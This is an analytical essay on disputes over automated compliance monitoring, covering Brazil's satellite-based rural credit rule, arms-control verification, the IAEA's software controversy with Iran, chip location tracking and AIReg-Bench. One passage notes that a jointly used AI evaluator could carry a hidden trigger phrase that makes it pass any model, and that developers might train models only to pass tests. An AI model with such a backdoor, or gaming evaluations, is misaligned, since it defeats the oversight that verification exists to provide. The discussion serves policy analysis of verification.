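# Disputes over automated compliance monitoring: accuracy, contestation and trust between states

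## How automated compliance monitoring works and where disputes begin

Automated compliance monitoring uses software to search satellite images, sensor readings or documents for signs that a state, a firm or a person has broken a rule. Governments use it against illegal forest clearing and methane leaks, and anti-doping bodies use it to pick out suspicious blood profiles. Some proposals would extend it to weapons treaties and agreements on AI development. The software produces an alarm, which is a signal that somebody may have broken a rule. A finding is a conclusion by an authorized person or body that the evidence does or does not show a violation. Several steps separate an alarm from a finding, and the party under suspicion can object at each.

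Brazil's check on farm loans is a good first example because the government has published nearly every step. The National Monetary Council, which sets the country's lending rules, requires banks to check, before offering subsidised rural credit, whether anyone cleared native vegetation on the farm after 31 July 2019. Banks look the farm up on a list compiled by the environment ministry (MMA). MMA's *Nota Explicativa da Metodologia* (2026) explains the method. The ministry takes maps of cleared land from Prodes, a satellite programme of the National Institute for Space Research (INPE), lays them over the farm boundaries in the national land registry, and adds up the overlap on each farm. A farm goes on the list if the total exceeds 6.25 hectares in the Amazon, 5 in the Cerrado savanna or the Pantanal wetland, or 2 elsewhere.

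Suppose the list shows seven hectares of detected clearing on a farm in the Cerrado whose owner wants a loan. The ministry warns that an overlap creates no presumption of illegality, since the clearing may have had a permit. But the bank must refuse credit for that area unless the owner provides an accepted document. *Adiamento de nova regra do crédito rural beneficia propriedades desmatadas no MT* (Bronoski, 2026) lists three: a clearing permit, a plan to restore or regularise the land, or a technical report showing that no clearing took place after the cut-off date. The farmer can therefore lose the loan before anybody has concluded that they did anything wrong. Most of the disputes are about what should follow from an alarm and who should have to follow it up.

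### From rule to consequence

An automated compliance monitoring system starts with a rule and a measurable sign that someone has broken it. The system collects data, computes a score from it, and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. A person then reviews the alarm and makes a finding, which leads to a consequence.

Monitoring software detects signs of a breach rather than the breach itself, so a monitored party can object that the sign is the wrong one. A satellite can record that vegetation has gone, but not whether it was cleared without permission, which is the offence. Goulart, Rios and Ananias (2026) make this objection in *Restrição de Operações de Crédito Rural por Incidência de indício de desmatamento*, a technical note for the farm lobby CNA. Proposed agreements on AI have the same difficulty. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines a deal under which the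 United States and China would declare every AI training run above a set quantity of computation. Computation is attractive because it can be measured, but it is only a proxy for what worries the two governments. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concede that even perfect proof that a run stayed under the limit would not show whether the limit addressed the danger. Panda (2026), drawing lessons for AI from nuclear verification in *Trust, but P(verify)*, calls definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)".

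Brazil's list combines two datasets, and either can be wrong. Landowners declare their own boundaries in the registry, and Goulart and colleagues put the share of registrations that the state has validated at 7.2%. The satellite map is coarse at the edges, so INPE's *Uso de dados Prodes para avaliar conformidade ambiental* (2026) advises users to examine a strip 60 metres wide (two satellite pixels) inside the property line and to consider disregarding overlaps that fall there. The ministry says it simply intersects the two datasets and relies on the hectare limits to absorb small errors. But a 60-metre error along one kilometre of shared fence puts six hectares of a neighbour's clearing on the wrong farm. That is enough to block a loan in the Cerrado, though it is a quarter of a hectare below the limit in the Amazon.

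The score in the Brazilian system is a number of hectares, calculated with geometry and no AI. In other systems, the score comes from a model trained on examples. The objection there is bias, meaning that the model may be wrong more often for some parties than for others, typically those its examples covered badly. Errors can also fall unevenly without a trained model. Goulart and colleagues report that some farmers lost credit after removing an old orchard, preparing fallow land for planting, or replacing eucalyptus with coffee. They give no count, so it is hard to tell how common these cases are. If the reports are right, though, the errors mostly affect people whose crops look like forest from above.

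A threshold turns the score into an alarm, and a monitored party will often say that it is too low. Measurement cannot settle the argument, because the choice of threshold depends on how much error of each kind somebody is willing to accept. Daley gives the example of the 1963 negotiation over a nuclear test ban. Seismology could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides haggled over on-site inspections. Moscow offered three a year and Washington wanted seven, and neither number came from a seismologist. Brazil's hectare limits are the same sort of choice. Raising the Cerrado limit from 5 to 6.25 hectares would spare some farmers with a badly drawn fence line from suspicion, but also some who illegally cleared six hectares.

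A review should follow each alarm, but the accused may object that nobody competent looked at the case or that they never saw the reviewer's evidence. A Brazilian farmer who disputes the map must go to INPE, and the ministry updates its list with INPE's corrections only once a month, so even a successful challenge may reach the bank some weeks late. Nassar (2026) complains in *Paradoxo do Prodes, eficiência no monitoramento, lentidão na regularização*, an opinion piece from the soy industry, that monitoring is efficient but regularisation is slow. The accused may also have to sue to see the evidence. In October 2026, Queiroz (2026) reported in *Justiça manda Caixa mostrar dados de crédito rural* on a farmer in Goiás whose loan of R$490,800 had been reclassified by the state bank Caixa. A federal court ordered the bank to produce the satellite images and the criteria it had used, and provisionally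 suspended the effects of default.

The last two links are the finding and the consequence, and the objection to them concerns authority. Goulart and colleagues argue that under Brazil's Forest Code, the environmental agency first identifies the offence, the landowner can then mount a defence with deadlines and appeals, and only after that can credit be blocked, and only by an embargo. Repórter Brasil's *Amid ‘Super El Niño’, Brazilian state bank maintains rural credit for farm* explains that an embargo is an administrative sanction that forbids environmentally harmful production on the land. Under the new rule, they say, the consequence comes first, and a finding follows only if the farmer forces one. Their description of the rule seems fair, even though it comes from a lobby.

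There is also a case against waiting for a formal sanction before cutting off credit. Rondônia Dinâmica's *Crédito rural financiou R$ 92,4 bi em áreas com alertas ambientais* (2026) cites figures from MapBiomas, a Brazilian mapping project, showing that about 15% of public rural credit between 2019 and 2025, in 831,000 loans, went to properties with alerts for deforestation or degradation. Many of those alerts may concern legal clearing. But Bronoski's report also identifies farms in Mato Grosso that kept drawing subsidised loans despite records of illegal clearing, and some of them will continue to receive loans if every case must wait for a formal sanction.

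Consequences can also escalate in steps. For ambiguous evidence about AI development, Baker and colleagues describe responses that range from a request for clarification, through focused investigation and more intrusive access, to an emergency shutdown of the suspect's computing clusters.

### Who watches and who judges

Arms control has separate words for these jobs, though writers do not use them consistently. Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution* defines monitoring as gathering data relevant to an obligation, and verification as a political-level judgement on whether a party is keeping it. A UN panel of government experts, quoted in UNIDIR's *Arms control verification*, used "verification" for the whole process from collecting information to judging compliance. It is clearest to separate three steps: monitoring collects the data, verification tests them against the obligation, and someone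 with authority judges compliance.

Different bodies often do these jobs. Inspectors under the bilateral nuclear treaties could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". According to Ifft, this was because the limit made their work in the field less confrontational, and because a sound judgement might need information that a team at one site on one day did not have. The United States government divides the work in a similar way. When a president sends a treaty to the Senate, the State Department writes the assessment of verification and the intelligence agencies assess monitoring, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009). MapBiomas separates the jobs most fully. Its alert service checks automated deforestation alerts against sharper satellite images, publishes every loss of native vegetation it confirms, and leaves all questions of legality to users of the reports, including banks.

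Such a division protects the monitor's reputation for neutrality. It can also leave a hole in the middle. In the Brazilian case INPE maps clearing, the ministry computes an overlap and disclaims any view on the law, and the bank applies the list. Each body can truthfully tell the farmer that it has accused nobody. (The ministry's data file does, a little awkwardly, contain a column headed "judgement" for each year's clearing.)

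### False alarms and missed violations

An alarm system can raise a false alarm or miss a real violation. The invented counts below describe 1,000 farms, 50 of which have cleared land illegally.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal clearing | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No illegal clearing | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 farms checked, 50 are in violation, a base rate of 5%. The system catches 40 of these violators, a detection rate of 80%, and raises an alarm on 95 of the 950 compliant farms, a false-alarm rate of 10%. It is right about 895 farms, but 95 of its 135 alarms are false. Compliant farms outnumber violators by nineteen to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces more false alarms than correct ones. If violations were rarer, an even larger share of alarms would be false at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

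An overall accuracy figure therefore tells a farmer little about how far to trust an alarm. INPE's *Nota sobre a acurácia dos dados Prodes* (2026) defends the maps with, among other evidence, a test that found 88% accuracy with older clearing included. That figure measures whether the maps label land correctly, but the credit rule also depends on whether the clearing was legal. If a farmer clears ten hectares with a valid permit, an alarm is false under the rule even though the satellite detected the clearing correctly, and better images would not prevent it. People often confuse this kind of false alarm with a mapping error. DATAGRO, an agricultural consultancy, reported an expert's warning about "false positives" in Prodes, where the term covered real clearing whose legal status nobody had established.

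The absence of an alarm does not prove compliance either. In the invented table, ten of the 865 farms without an alarm had broken the law. Ifft similarly advises that international inspectorates may know enough to say that a state is in breach but should be slow to certify that it is not, because they may have visited the wrong site or come at the wrong time. In practice, nobody knows the table's row totals, the numbers of farms that broke the law and that complied. Someone has to supply the ground truth, the answer that counts as correct when measuring the system, perhaps by visiting a sample of farms, and the parties may dispute that too.

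### Three kinds of dispute

Most of these objections come down to one of three disagreements, and a remedy for one does little for the others.

Some disputes are over what happened, such as whether a piece of land was an orchard or a forest. These can be settled with more evidence, like a sharper image, an older photograph, a field visit or, between states, an on-site inspection.

Other disputes are over what the rule means. If scrub has grown up on a fallow field and the farmer ploughs it, both sides may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether anyone removed "native vegetation". Whoever wrote the rule, a court, or a commission set up by the parties has to decide. Brazil's National Monetary Council has already had to settle some questions of this kind. Banco Central do Brasil's *CMN Resolution No. 5,303* (2026) specifies which older land-use permits a bank may accept and from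 what dates, and adds a formal commitment signed with the state environmental agency to the list of valid answers.

The third kind of dispute is over whether the monitor can be trusted, or should be allowed to act, at all. DATAGRO reported that the CNA had asked Brazil's Supreme Court to suspend the credit rule, and the lobby has backed a bill in Congress to strike it down. A better map would not satisfy anyone who thinks banks should not police forests. The remedies are to change who runs the monitor, what it discloses and who can overrule it. Ifft writes that after the 2003 invasion of Iraq turned up no weapons of mass destruction, most of the world found the conclusions of respected international bodies more credible than those of any single country.

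The CNA's note mixes all three kinds of dispute. The orchards it cites are a question of fact, the fallow land is at least partly a question of meaning, and the complaint about banks is a question of authority. INPE responds only to the question of fact. It cites field expeditions to the Amazon and the Pantanal, and points out that users have contested few of the 6.5 million patches it mapped between 2001 and 2024. The expeditions are relevant evidence, but the low number of challenges is weaker evidence than it looks, because the count stops before the credit rule gave landowners a pressing reason to complain.

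The third kind tends to dominate between states. In *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, Podvig and Woolf (2019) studied compliance disputes under three treaties. They found that the joint commissions resolved many technical issues, but that success in raising and resolving compliance concerns often depended on political considerations rather than technical ones.

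### What is in use and what is only proposed

Automated monitoring has become a pressing issue because older ways of verifying arms control are disappearing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and its on-site inspections had stopped in 2020. Verification now depends more on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, and this has led people to ask whether AI could fill part of the gap. The United States has proposed an AI verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, published by Georgetown Security Studies Review, notes that the convention has never had a standing verification regime.

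Deforestation mapping, methane alerts and the statistical screening of athletes' blood are all in operation. Brazil's requirement that banks check satellite deforestation data for rural credit took effect on 1 April 2026 for farms above four fiscal modules (a unit of land that varies from place to place), as AP reported in *Brazilian banks to verify satellite deforestation data for rural credit* (2026). Six weeks later the council postponed the requirement to January 2027 for the largest farms, July 2027 for the middle group and January 2028 for the smallest.

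The AI system for the biological weapons treaty and Daley's agreement on declaring training runs are both still proposals. Baker and colleagues set out six ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, from security features inside the chips to interviews with staff. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could begin with little preparation. They judge that the methods that rely on chips, network taps and power sensors will probably stay open to evasion until much more research and construction is done.

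## Choosing who runs the monitor and what it may see

Before software can look for violations, the parties have to decide who will run it and which data it will receive. Brazil's government could decide both by decree, because it makes the rule and owns the satellite programme. Rival states have no common government to decide for them. They can rely on their own separate satellites and sensors, run a system jointly, give the job to an international body, or buy the service from a private company.

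### Four possible monitors

The main advantage of a state's own satellites is that it can use them without anyone else's agreement. They also work well for large objects. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, but nearly two years later the US State Department could still judge "with high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits, according to Morić and Korda (2025) in *Inspections without Inspectors*. Convincing others is harder, because releasing a secret image shows the violator what the satellite can see, and so what to hide next time. Governments therefore often publish only the accusation. Vaynman (2021) writes in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that such claims tend to have the flavour of "just trust us". Commercial satellite images help because anyone can buy them and check.

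A jointly run system gives both sides a say in the instruments. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states flew observation aircraft over each other's territory along visible routes, with sensors that both sides had approved. The United States still left in November 2020, and some in Washington complained that Russia was using the flights to study American infrastructure. Approving the sensors did not give either side control over how the other used the photographs.

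An international body can claim to have no enemies, and it can teach every member how its methods work. Vaynman's example is the sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests under the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. Member states understand the tools well, and the treaty's organisation practises verification with them. But an international inspectorate depends on the monitored state for access, and it reports to a board of governments that may use its findings for their own purposes.

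Private companies can often supply better software than an inspectorate could afford to develop. They lose trust mainly because of their other customers. A state under inspection has reason to worry about a supplier that also works for its enemies' armed forces, even if the supplier shares no data between the two contracts.

### Why better monitoring can prevent a deal

All four kinds of monitor meet the same obstacle once they need to see inside the monitored state. In "Why Arms Control is So Rare", Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that information that proves compliance can also help an enemy win a war. To show that it keeps no banned missile at any of its bases, a state has to reveal where the bases are, and the other side can use that information for targeting. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off, and Vaynman's 2021 paper develops the idea. People usually explain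 the failure of arms control by the fear of cheating, which more monitoring could ease, but the trade-off means that more monitoring can also make the monitored state less secure.

On this argument, an agreement is possible only if *m* ≤ *s*, where *m* is the least transparency that would expose a militarily serious violation and *s* is the most that the monitored state can allow without weakening itself. If *m* is larger, the two sides may continue an arms race that neither wants, even though both would have complied with an agreement. *m* is low for big, visible weapons but higher for a secret nuclear weapons programme, because one undetected success would change the balance of power.

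New technology can shift both limits. If a state can see enough from outside, the trade-off disappears, because signing a treaty exposes nothing new. If it has to get inside, much depends on what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, the parties' ability to limit what an instrument collects and prove to each other that the limit holds. Human inspectors do rather badly by this standard. The host can decide where they walk and how long they stay, but not where they look, and taking away their notes does not erase what they remember. A fixed camera with an agreed resolution does better. Better ways of hiding violations also raise *m*, while better ways of shielding unrelated secrets raise *s*.

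AI improves monitoring from outside. Intelligence agencies already have more images than their analysts can look at, and AI could help sort them, track mobile missiles and pick out small nuclear tests in seismic records. But AI worsens the trade-off for monitoring inside a state. The host can no longer tell which recordings are harmless, because the monitoring state may combine a minor detail with other information and learn something valuable. This lowers *s*. The monitoring state could reassure the host by revealing its algorithms, but those are also secret, and even developers cannot fully explain what their neural networks do. AI also helps cheats design decoys and fake satellite images, which raises *m*. Vaynman concludes that small satellites make agreements more likely and that AI makes them less likely.

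Part of her case rests on the strange failures of the image classifiers of the time and is probably out of date. The argument about demonstrable control has become stronger, because a host can safely hand over less data as systems become able to infer more from it. Russia's conduct fits the theory, though Russia also had other motives. When President Putin announced the suspension of New START, he accused the Americans of seeking Russia's strategic defeat while they "keep trying to get to our nuclear facilities".

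### Satellites with the host's help

To get around the problem, Morić and Korda propose keeping inspectors out and having the host show its weapons to passing satellites, a method they call "cooperative technical means". The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, published their plan in November 2025, three months before New START expired. Older treaties only required a state not to block the other side's satellites, but under this plan it would help them. The United States and Russia would keep New START's limits, resume exchanging data, and uncover particular weapons on request.

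| Item | What satellites could show | What the host would do | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | New construction, loading equipment, perhaps a missile inside | Open chosen silo doors in an agreed time window and announce loading | Whether the object inside is a decoy |
| Submarines | Boats in port and their open launch tubes | Open the hatches and announce departures from underground bases | At commercial resolution, whether a tube holds a missile |
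| Heavy bombers | Number, type and location | Paint a code on each aircraft that satellites can read | What the aircraft is carrying |
| Mobile launchers | Vehicles at their bases | Mark the vehicles and bring them into view when not on patrol | The total number, and where the others are |
| Warheads on missiles | The number of re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads | Uncover the front of a chosen missile | Whether each cone holds a nuclear warhead |
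| Warheads in storage | Traffic and disturbed ground near the bunkers | Restrict traffic and put markers on the roads | Whether a few warheads have moved |

How well this works depends on how sharp the images are. Good commercial satellites record detail down to about 30 centimetres, which is enough to look into an open silo but perhaps not to tell whether it contains a missile. Military satellites record finer detail. After President Trump tweeted a classified picture of a failed Iranian launch in 2019, outside analysts worked out that American satellites could resolve 10 centimetres or less. Satellites also have to pass overhead often enough. Loading a large Russian missile takes about 12 hours, so a longer gap between passes would leave time to load one unseen.

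AI would do much of the image analysis. An algorithm would count and classify the bombers in images from radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, then direct a sharper optical satellite to read the painted codes. Other algorithms would compare successive radar passes over a warhead store and raise an alarm if anything unusual had disturbed the ground. Morić and Korda suggest laying metal chains across the access roads to make trucks easier to detect, since a truck would move the chains but wind would not.

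This is a good design by Vaynman's standard. The host chooses when to uncover a weapon within the agreed window, and physics limits what a camera can record from several hundred kilometres up. The AI runs on the monitoring state's computers and never enters the host's bases, so nobody needs to prove what it does there. But other countries' satellites could also count the warheads on display, so Morić and Korda propose keeping the windows short and sending the times through secure channels.

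AI cannot recover a fact that the image does not contain. A warhead and a good decoy look the same from orbit, so a better classifier would not help. New START's inspectors could at least use radiation detectors to check that an object declared non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear. Suspicious activity may also have an innocent explanation, since a crane beside a silo could be there for maintenance rather than to load a missile. Morić and Korda would look for patterns over years because, they argue, large-scale cheating would require an implausible amount of apparent maintenance. They would also treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence, and they point out that even on-site inspections rarely caught violations directly.

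The plan's proponents claim that their measures could provide the same transparency as New START, but they also admit that violations would at first be less likely to be caught. The admission seems more accurate. The plan would probably detect a build-up of hundreds of warheads but miss a handful.

### The IAEA, Palantir and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its dispute with Iran shows how an international body can come under suspicion because of its software. Much of the writing about the software is allegation, so this account starts with what the agency has documented.

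Mosaic is short for Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology. "Safeguards" is the IAEA's word for its inspections and related checks. When the project ended, the IAEA (2018) reported that it had cost €41 million over three years and that 150 in-house professionals had produced more than 20 applications. Most of these seem to be administrative software. *The Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)* (Abazi and Coyne, 2018) describes tools for planning inspections, keeping accounts of nuclear material and exchanging data with governments, which together replaced a 20-year-old mainframe. The project also increased the agency's intake of open-source information from tens of thousands of items a year to 140 million.

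A tool called the Collaborative Analysis Platform comes closer to what the critics describe. Claude, Coyne and Calle (2017) explain in *Data Fusion at Scale* that the agency developed it because information was growing faster than analysts could follow. According to Iancu, who also works at the agency, it lets teams of analysts search hundreds of millions of items for signs of nuclear activity and compare what they find with what a state has declared. On this account, people interpret the leads that the software produces.

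The link with Palantir, an American data-analysis company with military and intelligence customers, comes from press reports. PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025) says that the agency hired the company in 2015 for the $50 million Mosaic project, and that Bloomberg News later described its technology as central to inspections in Iran. The agency's 2018 release does not mention Palantir. At the exchange rate of the time, €41 million was a little under $50 million, so the figure critics quote as the price of a Palantir system is probably the budget of the whole overhaul, including in-house staff.

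One thoughtful warning about the software, from 2018, concerned the data going into it. ScheerPost's *Palantir's Shadow War on Iran* (2025), a hostile account, quotes Bloomberg's report from that year. By then, it says, Mosaic was processing files that the Israeli intelligence service Mossad had stolen from Tehran. Ali Vaez, an Iran specialist at the International Crisis Group, worried that the files might be "dirty", since Mossad "prides itself on deception". He said even a little false information could set off needless snap inspections and wreck the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. A search that looked like a "fishing expedition" could also make Iran less willing to admit inspectors. Better pattern-matching would not remove the risk of false information, because a forged document can still fit a pattern.

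In June 2025 these worries became an accusation by Iran against the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi. On 9 June Grossi told the agency's Board of Governors that he could not assure it that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful while Iran left questions unanswered (UN News, 2025). On 12 June the Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined the attack, bombing nuclear sites. News Sniffer's *Iran blames IAEA chief's 'betrayal' for strikes on nuclear sites* records the Iranian foreign ministry's charge that Grossi's "biased report" had been used to craft the Board's resolution and justify the attack. Grossi told CNN that the report "could hardly be a basis for military action", and that the agency had no indication of a systematic programme to make a weapon.

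Some writers soon went further and claimed that an algorithm had produced the case against Iran. *The IAEA's MOSAIC Weapon* (Klarenberg, 2025) portrays the software as an espionage tool. Transcend Media Service's *The Key Nuclear Allegation That Started the Iran-Israeli War* asserts that Mosaic shaped the agency's report of 31 May and that it infers "hostile intent" from indirect signs such as metadata. The article adds that Iran leaked documents that, according to Iran, showed Grossi sharing the software's output with Israel.

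There are several reasons to doubt the stronger claim. The Ron Paul Institute carries the same passage as Transcend almost word for word, so the two are not independent confirmation. The passage treats Mosaic as a single predictive engine originally built to find insurgents, whereas the agency describes some twenty custom-made applications. Software might have helped to decide where inspectors looked, but some of the agency's questions were based on physical evidence. The International Crisis Group quotes Grossi telling the Board about man-made uranium particles at a place that Iran had not declared.

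At a press conference in New York on 29 October 2025, an Iranian journalist told Grossi that an IAEA report had led to a war. The UN's own record, UNifeed's *UN / IAEA GROSSI PRESSER* (2025), quotes the reply, "This is something that I vigorously reject." Grossi added that the report contained nothing fundamentally different from what the agency had said for years. The denial about AI is less well documented. Citizen Portal's *Grossi: IAEA uses AI tools to sort information* (2025), an AI-written summary, apparently of the same press conference, with a warning that it may contain errors, quotes Grossi as dismissing the idea that the agency relies on "some mysterious AI platform" whose conclusions "we follow blindly". According to the summary, AI helps to filter and order information, and inspectors draw the conclusions. UNifeed's selected quotations do not include that exchange.

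If the summary is accurate, Grossi's denial addresses the claim that an algorithm reached the verdict, but not the more modest worry that a program filtering millions of documents affects which ones an analyst reads. Iran has no way to check whether the filter was fair. The agency could publish the filter, but then every state with something to hide could study it. An international body therefore has much the same difficulty with demonstrable control as a rival government.

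The attacks reduced inspectors' access far more than the argument over software did. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. An understanding brokered in Cairo in September let inspections resume, according to Arab News' *Iran 'is not and was not' developing nuclear weapons* (2025), and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025). Another war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were attacked again, Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports. In June Grossi said inspections would go ahead under a memorandum both presidents had signed, but Iran said inspections would have to wait for a final deal, according to WNYC's *U.N. nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran*.

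Iran's stated objection is to the bombing. Press TV, an Iranian state outlet, gives the government's view in *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026) that normal inspections under continuous attack would be "irrational". Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, remained unaccounted for. The agency had been monitoring the bombed sites by satellite, which can't measure how much uranium is in a sealed container. In October 2025 Grossi told the Associated Press (2025) that the agency had detected movement at the sites.

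### Locating exported AI chips

A different problem arises when the monitor is built into a product that one rival sells to another. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade these restrictions by buying chips through shell companies in countries such as Malaysia and relabelling them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

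In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which called for tracking exported chips, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also backed exploring the idea. The bill did not prescribe a method, but a popular candidate is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that proves its identity, and the server times the round trip. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance *d* from the server must satisfy

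*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* the time for the round trip. Each millisecond allows at most 150 kilometres. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. Ordinary network congestion also delays replies, so the test is much better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at proving that it was smuggled. The test's main weakness is its secret key. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that somebody who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Inspectors could instead visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras.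 These inspections could begin immediately, but they would reveal far more than a chip's rough location.

The industry's objections are mostly about cost and customers. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a feasibility review first. The bill allowed 180 days after enactment, while major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years. The direct costs look modest, though. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the software update might cost less than a million dollars and that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute says Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key. Losing foreign buyers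 is a more serious concern for the companies, since customers who dislike tracked chips might turn to Huawei.

Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, apparently because of the proposed legislation. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. Transformer correctly notes that timing a reply requires neither, but a Chinese buyer might not find that very reassuring. The buyer can confirm that the chip responds to a timing message, but it is much harder to confirm that the manufacturer's software does nothing else. Vaynman asks for a method that collects very little information and for proof that it collects no more. Timing meets the first requirement, but for the second the buyer has only the word of a company subject to American law.

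### An evaluator that rivals could both trust

Rivals might make more progress by building the monitor together. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could test each side's models. This is attractive because the system could examine everything while reporting almost nothing. A related cryptographic technique, the zero-knowledge proof, shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Vaynman mentions research on using such proofs to confirm that two nuclear warheads are the same without disclosing their design.

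If the United States and China agreed not to deploy any model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, each could load its model onto sealed computers for testing. An evaluator would question the model at length and report only whether it had passed. Neither government would see the other's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developers would not see the questions, so they could not train a model just to pass the test.

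The computers would have to be secure against both governments. Some chips already offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand a well-resourced state, and they call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The parties would also need proof that the model being tested was the one in use. They could get this by comparing its code and weights in the protected area during testing and again in deployment.

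Trusting the evaluator itself may be harder. Either side might have trained it to pass any model that used a certain phrase, and sharing its weights would not rule this out, because nobody can reliably detect such training by inspecting them. Joint training on agreed data would reduce the risk. The tests would also have to measure the right thing, and Scher and Thiergart say the science of evaluating models is still in its early stages. They say that verification by AI depends on "favorable developments" in the technology.

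A "fail" result without reasons would protect secrets, but it would leave the accused government with nothing to answer. An explanation might reveal how the model works or which questions the evaluator had asked. The parties could let a small joint panel see the reasons, though this would again expose secrets to people who could remember them. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready, so for now an agreement of this kind would probably still depend on letting inspectors into data centres.

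## Turning a rule into a test a machine can apply

Whoever runs a monitor has to define what counts as a violation. This is easy for Brazil's credit rule, because a computer can add up hectares and compare the total with a limit. Other rules are much vaguer. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires "appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" from high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. No instrument can measure whether a level is appropriate, so researchers and companies have begun to use large language models to read a developer's documents and judge whether the system complies.

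Measuring a model's accuracy means comparing its answers with a set of answers assumed to be correct, called the ground truth, and the measurement can be no more reliable than that set. Suppose a panel of experts supplies the answers for 100 cases and gets ten of them wrong. A perfect system would score 90%, while a system that gave the same answers as the panel, including the mistakes, would score 100%. The worse system would look better unless someone knew which ten answers were wrong.

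### Why legal rules often have no answer key

Inspectors can visit a site to see whether trees are still standing, although even "forest" needs a legal definition. They can't see in the same way whether a level of cybersecurity is "appropriate". Lawmakers sometimes choose such words deliberately. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) explains that a statute with several possible meanings is easier to pass because each drafter can support the meaning they prefer. Open wording is also easier to apply to unforeseen circumstances. Treaty negotiators have the same reasons to be vague, but turning their text into a test a machine can apply forces them to settle the meaning they left open.

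Courts and regulators usually narrow a rule's meaning after it is written. Some judges have tried asking a language model what a term means. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge who used ChatGPT to explore the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The word can refer to reshaping land for its looks or to routine maintenance of plants, among other things. Asking for *the* ordinary meaning assumes there is only one, and using a more capable model would not make that true.

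### AIReg-Bench

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of language models as compliance assessors. When the team built it, no court had interpreted the AI Act, and the technical standards intended to detail its requirements were unfinished. Developers rarely publish their compliance documents, so the team had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems. The systems had eight uses, including traffic safety, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. Each excerpt addressed one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The team steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a violation.

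Two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student did the scoring. Three of the six read each excerpt and rated the probability that the system complied, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). One excerpt described a traffic monitor trained mostly on data from affluent city districts. Outlying areas had about 35% of the roads but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system underestimated the danger there. The fictional developer had documented the problem, partly corrected it and warned users. The experts gave it 2, 3 and 3. The one who gave 2 found the developer's justifications unreasonable, but didn't go as low as 1 because the article on data has "few brightline requirements".

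To measure how far the experts agreed overall, the team used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement among the experts and *D*ₑ is the disagreement to expect if somebody shuffled their scores at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The experts reached 0.651, so they disagreed about 35% as much as random scoring would. Marino and colleagues call this moderate agreement, too low for strong conclusions.

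Much of the disagreement came from two experts. One tended to score low, with an average bias of −0.917 points, and the other high, with a bias of +0.600. Without them, alpha rises to 0.786. The team kept them in to avoid dropping data after seeing the results. This also seems right because real inspectorates employ both strict and lenient people, and a firm's result may depend on which one it gets.

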